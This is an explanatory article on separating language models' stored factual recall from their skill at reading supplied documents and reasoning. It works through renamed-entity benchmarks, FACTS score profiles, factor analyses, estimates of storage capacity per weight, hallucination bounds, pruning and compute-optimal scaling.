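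A model then wrote 6,290 pages about the invented world, and the researchers converted these into matching pages with the real names. They started with the invented version because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data, which contains nothing about an invented country. As a check, they told a model that the names were disguised, asked it to identify the real subject of each page, and dropped every page it got right.

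The two worlds share 1,200 questions of two to four steps. One asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and its twin asks the same about "Derek Veylan". The *knowledge advantage gap* is

gap = P_R − P_S

where P_R is the score with real names and P_S the score with invented ones. GPT-5 mini scored 21.6 closed-book on the real questions and 0.2 on the invented ones, so its gap was 21.6 − 0.2 = 21.4 points. When the researchers supplied the right documents, along with enough irrelevant ones to make ten, it scored 88.1 and 90.1. The gap was then 88.1 − 90.1 = −2.0, so the documents had more than made up for the missing knowledge.

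The table gives F1 scores for four of the study's six models, first with real names and then with invented names, with the gap in brackets. Some of the published gaps are 0.1 off the difference between the rounded scores.

| Model | Closed-book | Right documents supplied | One search | Search alternating with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 21.6, 0.2 (21.4) | 88.1, 90.1 (−2.0) | 49.8, 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3, 38.1 (16.2) |
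| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4, 0.6 (18.8) | 75.4, 80.3 (−4.9) | 37.3, 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8, 38.3 (8.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1, 1.6 (15.5) | 66.4, 76.7 (−10.3) | 41.0, 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7, 18.4 (12.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6, 1.8 (19.8) | 73.6, 82.8 (−9.2) | 43.5, 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3, 23.6 (14.7) |

With the right documents in the prompt, all four models did at least as well in the invented world as in the real one. Both gpt-oss models did clearly better with invented names, but GPT-5 mini's margins of error overlap, so its gap could easily be zero. Gu and colleagues think that stored knowledge about the real names distracts models from the text. The scoring, which measures word overlap, may also contribute. A model that knows a real king by another title might use that title and lose marks, whereas an invented king has only the name in the documents.

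When the models had to find the documents themselves with a single search, the gap grew for all four. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right documents. For GPT-5 mini, the first five results included 56.1% of the necessary documents in the real world but only 45.0% in the invented one. A model can also fill in a missing document from memory if the names are real, but not if they are invented.

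Alternating between searching and reasoning, so that each step could guide the next search, narrowed the gap. For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash this was a real improvement, because both scores rose and the score with invented names rose more. For gpt-oss-20b the gap also narrowed, from 20.8 to 12.3, but both scores fell. The gpt-oss models had trouble following the format of the prompt. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the score with invented names has risen, so testers should always report both scores alongside the gap.

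The study's other task tested navigation. All six models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, within 30 steps, for 1,000 pairs of pages. With only the links visible, GPT-5 mini reached the target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. Across the six models, the gap ranged from 15.4 to 31.0 percentage points.

Letting the models read the pages as well raised their success by 9 to 14 points in the invented world and by less than 6 in the real one. A gap of 9.1 to 21.7 points between the two worlds remained, even though both versions of a page contained the same information. One model heading for the Brussels metropolitan area page reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. No single page can replace this kind of knowledge, which helps a model choose where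 to look next.

So familiar names still helped the model when it had to find the information itself, but not when it was given the right documents. These results come from one pair of worlds, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that worlds built differently could give different results.

### A renamed test with the opposite result

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each and ten fictitious versions in which both names and numbers are changed. The nine models tested were given the article along with the question. All nine did significantly worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference other than arithmetic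 or reasoning about time.

The two studies found opposite effects even for the same model. With the documents supplied, gpt-oss-20b did 10.3 points better with invented names in *SYNTHWORLDS* and 7.0 points worse on *MemoReason*'s reasoning questions. Several differences between the studies might explain this. *SYNTHWORLDS* leaves out populations and measurements, while *MemoReason* changes them. *MemoReason*'s articles are about subjects such as the Apollo programme, about which a model has a lot of stored knowledge. *MemoReason*'s grading also includes a judge model that accepts different wordings, so a model doesn't lose marks for using another name for something. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

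Reasoning may also not be the main cause of the losses in *MemoReason*. On questions whose answer the article states outright, gpt-oss-20b's score fell by 7.0 points, the same as on the reasoning questions, and a second OLMo model lost slightly more on the stated-answer questions than on the reasoning ones. Unfamiliar names and numbers seem to make information harder to find. When models failed on a fictitious version, they rarely gave the real answer, so if memory helps, it mostly does so less directly than by supplying the answer.

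Some of the drop could come from flaws in the fictitious text, although Tighidet and colleagues worked hard to avoid them. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. Events have to stay in order, a group of players has to contain at least two people, and a person's lifespan can't be 800 years. An AI system drafted the rules and questions, but people corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, and checking took about two hours per document. That is manageable for a tester with ten documents and probably worth doing, because a contradiction introduced by careless renaming looks just like a weakness in the model.

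The real and renamed versions must also use the same questions. Tighidet and colleagues point out that an earlier test, CofCa, used different questions for its real and fictitious texts, so a difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap in results between the two.

### Altered rules and newer material

When a model may have memorised a procedure, the tester can change the rule, since invented names don't help in that case. In base ten, 312 × 47 is 14,664. In base eight, where the digits go up to 7 and "10" means eight, 312 × 47 is 17,306. A model that gets the base-ten product right and the base-eight product wrong may have learned multiplication only in its familiar form.

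The base-eight version may also just be harder for the model. Labellers can treat memorised products as background in base ten, but those products no longer apply in base eight (7 × 7 is 61), so the model has to work out or convert each one. Changing the base therefore makes some stored facts unusable, along with the practised procedure. Supplying a base-eight multiplication table would separate the two effects, and asking for a few one-digit products first would show whether the model has understood the rule.

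For programming, Gu and colleagues suggest renaming a whole library and all its functions. If the tester supplies documentation under the new names, remembered names such as "fillna" no longer help, but the model still has to know how to program.

Using material newer than the model avoids most of this work and keeps the text natural. But a new annual report may describe a firm whose products and directors the model already knows, so recall is ruled out only for the new facts. The material also stops being new once developers train the next model. Gu and colleagues give the example of ToolQA, a 2023 test meant to distinguish between questions a model could answer from memory and those that required outside information. It included school mathematics problems that ChatGPT got wrong at the time, but later models may have memorised many of the answers.

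If a model scores low on a test that uses only new or invented material, the reasoning may be too hard for it, or it may lack background knowledge it usually relies on. To tell which, the tester needs a matching version of the test with familiar content.

### Grading each step

All the designs so far infer what went wrong from the final answer, but a tester can also grade the steps. MuSiQue makes this easy because it includes the single-fact questions that make up each multi-step question. If a model can't say who succeeded the first President of Namibia, a tester can ask who the first president was, and then who succeeded Sam Nujoma. If the model answers both correctly, it knew the facts but failed to connect them.

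*FAC2E* (Wang et al., 2024) graded recall, use of knowledge and the final answer separately. It tested 15 models, all now long out of date, on questions adapted from 17 existing tests. On one group of questions, covering facts, common sense and understanding of texts, T5 scored 74.61 for stating the relevant knowledge and GPT-4 scored 81.86. For applying that knowledge, T5 scored 24.74 and GPT-4 scored 54.78. For the final answer, T5 scored 26.53 and GPT-4 scored 69.43. T5 appeared to know nearly as much as GPT-4 but to be much less able to use it.

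The difference is probably less dramatic than it looks. A program scored the statements of knowledge by how much of a reference text they covered, with no penalty for irrelevant material. The reference texts followed templates and the model had seen worked examples, so a model could probably get a fair score by imitating the wording. The final answers to multiple-choice questions were marked right or wrong, so seven points on the first scale can't be compared directly with 43 on the last.

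Wang and colleagues then supplied the missing steps to LLaMA 2, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. Giving it the relevant knowledge helped, and explaining how that knowledge applied helped more. With this assistance it reached about 90% of the performance of LLaMA 2-Chat, the version with that training. In the main results, however, it had already reached between 78% and 92% of the chat version's score on each of the four groups of tasks without help. Explaining how the knowledge applies can also come close to giving away the answer. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that these older models had trouble using what they knew.

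Supplying one step at a time is a good way to test a diagnosis. It is more reliable than reading a model's stated reasoning, because a model can write out a correct step and not use it, or leave out a step that it did use.

### From a pattern of results to a diagnosis

No single design separates recall from skill in every case, but using two or three together usually narrows down the cause. The diagnoses in the table apply only to patterns across many items, since any one answer can be a lucky guess or a slip.

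| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closed-book, right with the document | The model can read the text but hasn't stored the fact or can't recall it | Ask again closed-book with reasoning switched on |
| Right closed-book, and right with the document | Unclear, because it may be reading or remembering | Change the fact in the document, or rename the entities |
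| Gives the remembered answer when the document contradicts it | It relies on memory over the text, or has reason to doubt the text | Tell it which source to trust, and remove leftover clues to the old answer |
| Wrong even with the document | Weak reading or reasoning, or a faulty question | Supply only the sentence that matters, then one step at a time |
| Better with real names when it has to search, but not when it has the right documents | Stored knowledge helps it search | Compare how many of the necessary documents it finds in each version |
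| Better with real names even with the right documents | Familiar content helps it read, or the renamed text contains errors | See whether simple look-up questions suffer as well, and proofread the renamed text |
| Better with invented names | Memory interferes with reading, or the grading rejects other correct names | Read the real-name answers marked wrong |
| Right under the usual rule, wrong under an altered one | It has learned only the familiar form, or the altered task is harder | Try very simple cases, and supply any tables it needs |
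| Right on each step, wrong on the whole question | It has trouble connecting the steps | Supply the answer to the first step and ask for the rest |
| The answer changes with the order of the documents | It gives too much weight to position | Average over several orders |

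## Reading a profile that is strong on one side only

The FACTS results of December 2025 score the same 15 models on recall (FACTS Parametric) and on work from supplied documents (FACTS Grounding), so they show how often a model is good at one and poor at the other. The table uses figures from Cheng and colleagues, with ranks in brackets. The average also includes two tests not shown, one with questions about images and one in which models search the web.

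| Model | Documents (%) | Recall (%) | Recall questions declined (%) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4) | 76.4 (1) | 1.4 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1) | 63.2 (2) | 1.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3) | 55.8 (5) | 13.3 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 (10) | 58.6 (3) | 7.9 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 (14) | 57.1 (4) | 1.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5) | 30.6 (10) | 14.0 | 51.3 |
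| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 (12) | 51.5 (6) | 3.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2) | 30.7 (9) | 5.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 (11) | 43.2 (7) | 11.3 | 49.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 (6) | 29.0 (11) | 31.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 (9) | 33.2 (8) | 29.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 (7) | 16.0 (14) | 67.6 | 45.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 (8) | 20.4 (13) | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 (15) | 20.5 (12) | 10.5 | 37.6 |
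| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 (13) | 15.8 (15) | 14.4 | 36.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus is 25.9 points ahead of o3 on documents, and o3 is 26.5 points ahead on recall. Anyone choosing between them by their averages would miss this and call it a tie, since the averages differ by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error (about 1.9). Gemini 2.5 Flash is also uneven, ranking second on documents and ninth on recall.

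### How closely the two columns agree

Fifteen models make 105 pairs. In 62 of them, the same model does better on both documents and recall. In the other 43, one model does better on documents and the other on recall. If the two columns were unrelated, the same model would lead on both in about half the pairs.

The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

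ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 402 / (15 × 224) = 0.28

The relationship is weak and depends a lot on o3, whose ten-place difference contributes 100 of the 402. Without o3, the correlation is 0.41.

With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, so the table is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is only valid if the models are independent. Six come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, three from Google and two from xAI, and models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. The table is much better evidence that individual models can be very uneven, because gaps of 26 points are far larger than sampling error.

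### Checks to make before believing a difference

A score of 60% on one test doesn't mean the same as 60% on another. Claude 4.1 Opus ranks ninth on documents and eighth on recall, so it isn't a document specialist, even though it scored 54.8% on documents and 33.2% on recall. Its recall score is low mainly because FACTS Parametric includes only hard questions.

It is better to compare each score with those of the other models. The median is 56.1% on documents and 33.2% on recall. Claude 4.5 Opus is 6 points above the first and less than 3 below the second, so it leans only mildly towards documents. o3 is 20 points below the median on documents and 24 above it on recall. Most of the contrast between these two models therefore comes from o3. (Ranks and medians depend on which models are in the table, so a different set could change this picture.)

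Ranks can make small differences look large. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on documents, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are less than a point behind, with margins of error of about two points each, so it could easily be fourth. It ranks ninth on recall, but could be anywhere from eighth to eleventh. The gap between its document and recall ranks is still substantial.

**Abstention.** GPT-5 mini, which declined two-thirds of the recall questions, ranks seventh on documents and fourteenth on recall. Counting only the questions it attempted, it got 49.6% right and ranks seventh on recall too, so its uneven profile may be mostly due to the questions it declined. But that accuracy is probably inflated, since a model presumably declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong. If GPT-5 mini had answered every question, its accuracy would probably have been between 16.0% and 49.6%.

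Declining questions doesn't explain Claude 4.5 Opus's low accuracy. It declined only 14.0% of the questions and was right on 35.5% of the rest, compared with 58.2% for o3. Declining also doesn't explain the weak correlation between the columns. Ranking all 15 models by accuracy on attempted questions instead of overall accuracy raises the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.34.

The scoring rule can also change which model looks best at recall. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy, at 57%, but third on the net score.

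FACTS Grounding penalises responses that add facts from outside the document, even true ones. A knowledgeable model has more of them to add, so this rule alone could produce a profile like o3's. But o4-mini ranks last on documents and has poor recall, which suggests that the two OpenAI models share some habit that has little to do with how much they know. To identify that habit, a tester would have to read a sample of failed responses and count how many contradict the document, how many add something true, how many add something false and how many don't answer the request.

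Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are the judges for FACTS Grounding, and they rank second and third on it. Each therefore grades its own responses, although the other model's verdict counts equally. Some evidence suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash's high rank doesn't depend on grading itself. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which lists 13 models' scores on the test's original version, also puts it second, with 85.3%. Three older models judged that version, although one of them was also a Gemini model.

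The same list shows that the level of a score means little on its own. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% under the old judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts under the new ones. Most of that drop probably comes from stricter grading.

**Question filters.** FACTS Search, the web search test, excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models, with 60.0%. The other models could still answer some of the remaining questions from memory, which gave them an advantage. It is hard to say how much this affected the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made fewer searches per question than most models, but Gemini 3 Pro made almost the same number and came first.

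**Settings.** GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower on all four tests, by 15 to 20 points on documents and search. This may be because the two models ran with different amounts of reasoning. Before concluding that a new model has lost an ability, a tester should check that the settings match.

The best remaining check is a second test of the same capability. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recall is also weak on a second test. In Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 29.3% on SimpleQA Verified, almost the same as its 29.0% on FACTS. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified. Google made both tests, so an outside one is more convincing. On AA-Omniscience in March 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 55.9% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 46.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's lead was 9.5 points, compared with 46 points over Claude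 4.5 Opus on FACTS. Anthropic's newer model may know more, or the FACTS questions may suit Gemini better, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Newer FACTS scores

In March 2026, different models still led the two columns. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led on recall with 78.9% and GPT-5.2 led on documents with 76.2%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been more uneven than Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 85.6% on search and averaged 67.7% over the four tests, so its scores on documents and images must add up to about 106. If it matched Gemini 3 Pro's 46.1% on images, it scored only about 60% on documents, nine points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. No model had scored above 46.9% on images, so its document score can't have been much below 60%.

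Two leading models are too few to recompute the correlation, and newer models have overtaken both. On a general index of ability described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 30 and Gemini 4 Argon scores 53. Profiles also change between generations, so a family's old profile is poor evidence about its current models. The four Claude models in the FACTS table ranked between eighth and thirteenth on recall, but Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

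### Factor analysis

Two tests from one suite can't show whether recall and skill separate more generally. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked for such patterns in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, a method from psychology for explaining many test scores by a few underlying quantities, called factors.

The method starts by putting all the tasks on a common scale, with the same mean and spread. It then assumes that

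score of model i on task j = λ_j1 × θ_i1 + … + λ_j8 × θ_i8 + ε_ij

θ is the model's strength on each of the eight factors, and λ, the *loading*, is how strongly the task depends on that factor. ε is the part specific to the task. A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. Because Maimon and colleagues required the factors to be uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over all eight. For example, CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation) has a loading of 0.88 on one factor and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles) has 0.86, so that factor adds 0.88 × 0.86 ≈ 0.76 to their predicted correlation.

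They kept eight factors, enough to explain 85% of the variance, and had language models suggest names based on the tasks with the highest loadings. The names are:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- document reading, retrieval and summarisation
- truthful instruction-following
- specialised domain knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
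- faithful summarisation and quantitative precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Despite their names, the document-reading and domain-knowledge factors do not cleanly separate skill from facts. The domain-knowledge factor includes MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (loading 0.80), but also GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.46). Its highest loading is for BoolQ (0.84), whose yes-or-no questions normally come with a passage containing the answer. MMLU, which many people treat as a knowledge test, loads mainly on entailment and bias (0.64). TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has a loading of 0.42 on graduate-level reasoning, and the paper's discussion groups it with document reading.

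Summarisation tasks also fall on different factors. XSum is on the document factor, while SQuALity has its main loading (0.78) on the precision factor, alongside mathematics. So the analysis supports a distinction between reading documents and answering some kinds of expert question, but it doesn't divide the tasks into facts and skills.

Some of the factors are also much better supported than others. All eight reappeared when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models. But the task that loads highest on the social and ethical judgement factor has a loading of only 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance in that task. When they fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error was three to four times as large as for the earlier models. The eight factors may therefore describe late-2026 models less well.

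### One general ability or several?

Other studies find that a single factor explains most of the differences between models:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 tests, and one factor explained 75% of the variance.
- In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) the figure was almost 70%, with up to three factors standing out from chance.
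- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a related method on 19 models and five tests, and its first component explained 90%.

These results are strong evidence against what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, that each test measures an ability unrelated to the rest. They conflict much less with Maimon and colleagues' eight factors than they seem to, for three reasons.

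The same correlations can fit either a general factor plus a contrast between recall and document use, or separate factors for each. Suppose a recall test and a document test both load 0.8 on a general factor, and a second factor raises one score and lowers the other, with loadings of 0.4 and −0.4. The predicted correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. If there is instead a "recall" factor and a "document" factor, and each test loads 0.85 on its own factor and 0.28 on the other, the predicted correlation is 2 × 0.85 × 0.28, which also rounds to 0.48. The correlation therefore can't show which description is right. Analysts who want factors that are easy to name usually choose the second description, which spreads the general factor across the recall and document factors.

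Second, the share explained by a general factor depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the correlation between two tests will be 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. Among models of similar general ability, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it will be 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26. A sample that mixes tiny models with the best available will therefore show a strong general factor, even if the models a buyer is considering differ mainly in their specific strengths. I don't think this fully explains the FACTS result, because those 15 models vary widely on both columns.

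Third, a factor can only appear if the tests measure it. The five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover exam questions, mathematics and programming, but not faithful summaries of documents, so a strong general factor there is weak evidence on whether recall and document work rise together. Even scores on similar tests don't always rise together. The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

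*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor common to all the tests in its data set, but GPQA and MMLU-Pro remained correlated after accounting for that factor. The paper attributes this to both tests relying on retrieving and applying knowledge. That is plausible, but both tests also consist of hard multiple-choice questions, which could produce the same correlation.

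### When one average is enough

If one model beats another on every test that matters, any sensible average ranks it higher. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude 4.5 Opus on all four FACTS tests, so a buyer choosing between those two didn't need to decide how to weight the tests.

For Claude 4.5 Opus and o3, the weights decide the result. Using only documents and recall, and giving documents a weight of w, the two models tie when

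62.1w + 30.6(1 − w) = 36.2w + 57.1(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.51. Claude 4.5 Opus wins above that and o3 wins below it. This treats a point on one test as worth the same as a point on the other, which is hard to justify when the scales differ.

Tests with equal weights in an average can still have unequal influence on the ranking. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) defines the overall score as the plain average of the four accuracies. Recall scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%, so recall separates the models much more. The ranking by average correlates at 0.92 with the ranking on recall but only at 0.52 with the ranking on documents. Someone who picks a model for summarising by its FACTS average is therefore relying largely on a recall test.

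An average is reasonable for narrowing a large field to a shortlist, but the choice between the shortlisted models should depend on their separate scores. Across 13 models, Maimon and colleagues found that a simple average of task scores correlated at about 0.86 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But two models with nearly identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different strengths across the eight factors.

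## Why recall and skill come apart in size and training

The usual explanation for why a model can be strong at recall but weak at skill, or the reverse, is that the two use its weights differently. A model has to store each arbitrary fact separately, because it can't infer from anything else it has learned that a particular pump maker dates from 1923. A procedure such as summarising works in much the same way on every document, so the model can use the same weights for all of them, and each new example in the training text can improve the skill. If this is right, smaller models should lose facts before they lose skills, and developers should be able to favour one over the other by choosing the training text.

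### How much a fact costs to store

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses a company's founding year to show how much information a model must store for one fact. Picking one year out of the roughly 500 from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 *bits*, or nine yes-or-no questions. Knowing that the company makes electric pumps would rule out the earlier centuries, but the model would still have to store the remaining bits.

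Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits a model can hold (this is a different Li). They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Then they trained small models from scratch on biographies of these people and nothing else. Counting the choice between two pronouns, the number of possible sets of details for one person is

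2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴

where 67,200 is the number of possible birth dates. Picking out one set takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits.

When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their shape, and none stored more than 2.3. When it stated each fact 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits. Each of these invented people takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name, so the model could store 14 billion / 47.6 ≈ 294 million of them, or half as many at 1 bit per weight.

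The 2-bit figure is well supported for small models trained on this kind of text. Applying it to 7 billion weights is an extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had half a billion. Allen-Zhu and Li say that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. This claim is much less certain, because they counted the words (about 20 billion) but only estimated the information in them. Bojie Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight, so 2 bits may not be a firm ceiling.

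Real models seem to use their capacity less efficiently. At 2 bits per weight, the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 could hold 54 billion bits, nearly four times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, yet it had not stored 23% of the Wikipedia facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. One likely reason is that useful facts make up a small part of a model's training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts stated 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The training text therefore largely determines how close a model gets to the storage limit set by its number of weights.

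Bojie Li found the same dependence on size in models that people use. He put 1,400 questions, in seven levels of obscurity, to open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Across 93 models, the logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models recalled hardly any more than older ones of the same size, with accuracy rising by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. If models' efficiency at storing facts had improved as quickly as their efficiency at general tests, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

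The 91% is probably too high. To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This filter favours questions that larger models do better on. I find it harder to see how it would hide improvement over time, so I think the second result is more informative.

### Facts that the training text never stated

Even a larger model can't recall a fact that is missing from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such gaps should cause errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

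The argument is about facts that models never see, rather than facts they see only once. It relies on a statistical result: the share of observations that are the only one of their kind estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, about one in five of the next birds should belong to a species not yet on the list. In the same way, the share of birthdays stated only once estimates the share of questions that will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. For those people a model can only guess or abstain, and a guess will almost always be wrong.

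The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a text states birthdays 100 times, 80 times in total for ten celebrities and once each for 20 other people, the share is 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once. Counting statements is right because famous people also come up more often in questions.

The exact theorem is weaker than the example suggests. With at least 99% probability,

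error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far its stated probabilities depart from how often it is right. With s = 0.20 and perfect calibration, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%. A hundred million guarantee 18.0%. So "at least 20%" is a good approximation only when there is a very large amount of text.

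The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and states each fact in only one way, although Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. Its assumption that the model is calibrated matters more. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but later training can teach a model to avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. The missing facts still limit its accuracy, because it can't give the right answer.

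This argument doesn't apply to procedures, because their examples follow a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, notes that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors in arithmetic. Models do make such errors, but for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D, which required no extra facts.

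### What models lose when they get smaller

In 2023, Jin and colleagues tested whether shrinking a model harms recall first. They *pruned* models (set the least important weights to zero) and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%. Their four main models had 13 to 33 billion weights and came from Meta's OPT and LLaMA families.

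| Task | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Answer closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Answer questions with a document that contains the answer | 50–60% |
| Answer from a document that contradicts the stored fact | 70% |
| Learn a rule from labelled examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

Removing weights harmed recall before it harmed rule learning, as the storage explanation predicts. Even when each rule-learning example had eight numbers instead of four, the models could lose 80% of their weights before accuracy on the simplest kind of rule fell by 5%, so the task wasn't just too easy to reveal damage.

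The result for contradicting documents probably slightly overstates how well the models can still read after pruning. One OPT model's accuracy on this task rose by 9.7% after pruning. Pruning may have weakened its memory of the true answer, so that memory interfered less with its use of the document.

The size of the gap also depends on the pruning method and the models. With a second method, Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book trivia, 40% for the same kind of question with a document, and 50% for the simplest rules. For Pythia, another model family, they were 20%, 30% and 50%. Jin and colleagues pruned in steps of ten percentage points, so closed-book and open-book questions differed by a single step in these checks, but the order was the same each time.

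They also compared OPT models that Meta trained at different sizes on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. When the prompt contained the answer, the accuracy of a model with 6.7 billion weights was within 5% of the largest model's. This is better evidence about size than the pruning results, because none of these models had been damaged by pruning.

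### Choosing between more weights and more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million weights on 5 billion tokens. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best choice is the same for recalling facts as for writing code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

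Researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion weights at nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 data sets, nine for recall and ten for code. Compared with the model size that Meta's Llama 3 formula recommends at each budget, larger models trained on less text did best on every recall set, while smaller models trained on more text did best on every code set. The researchers formed this hypothesis on nine of the data sets and confirmed it on the other ten. However, the nine recall sets come from only four collections of questions, so they provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated sets would.

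The training text could have caused the difference. It was 58% factual documents and 20% code, so perhaps recall needed larger models only because there were so many facts to store. To check this, the researchers varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. For both recall and code, the best model size grew as their share of the text grew. At equal shares, the best size was still larger for recall than for code, and it grew faster. This supports a real difference between the two, but the researchers could run the check only at the smallest budget, and they used rough labels to decide which documents were factual.

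The paper also reports that the best model size can shift by almost 50%, but its abstract and introduction give different causes. Developers usually choose a model's size by measuring how well it predicts a sample of held-back text, called a *validation set*. According to the abstract, a badly chosen validation set can change the best size by nearly 50%. According to the introduction, the 50% shift comes from the mix of training text, and the figure for the validation set is "more than 30%".

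In the experiments, the best model size was larger when judged on validation sets of web text than on a validation set of code. The difference reached about 50% only when the training text contained a lot of factual material relative to code. With the original mix, it was just over 30% at the smallest budget and somewhat over 10% at the three largest. A developer who picks a model's size using only code would therefore choose one that is too small for recall, although the mistake seems to matter less as budgets grow.

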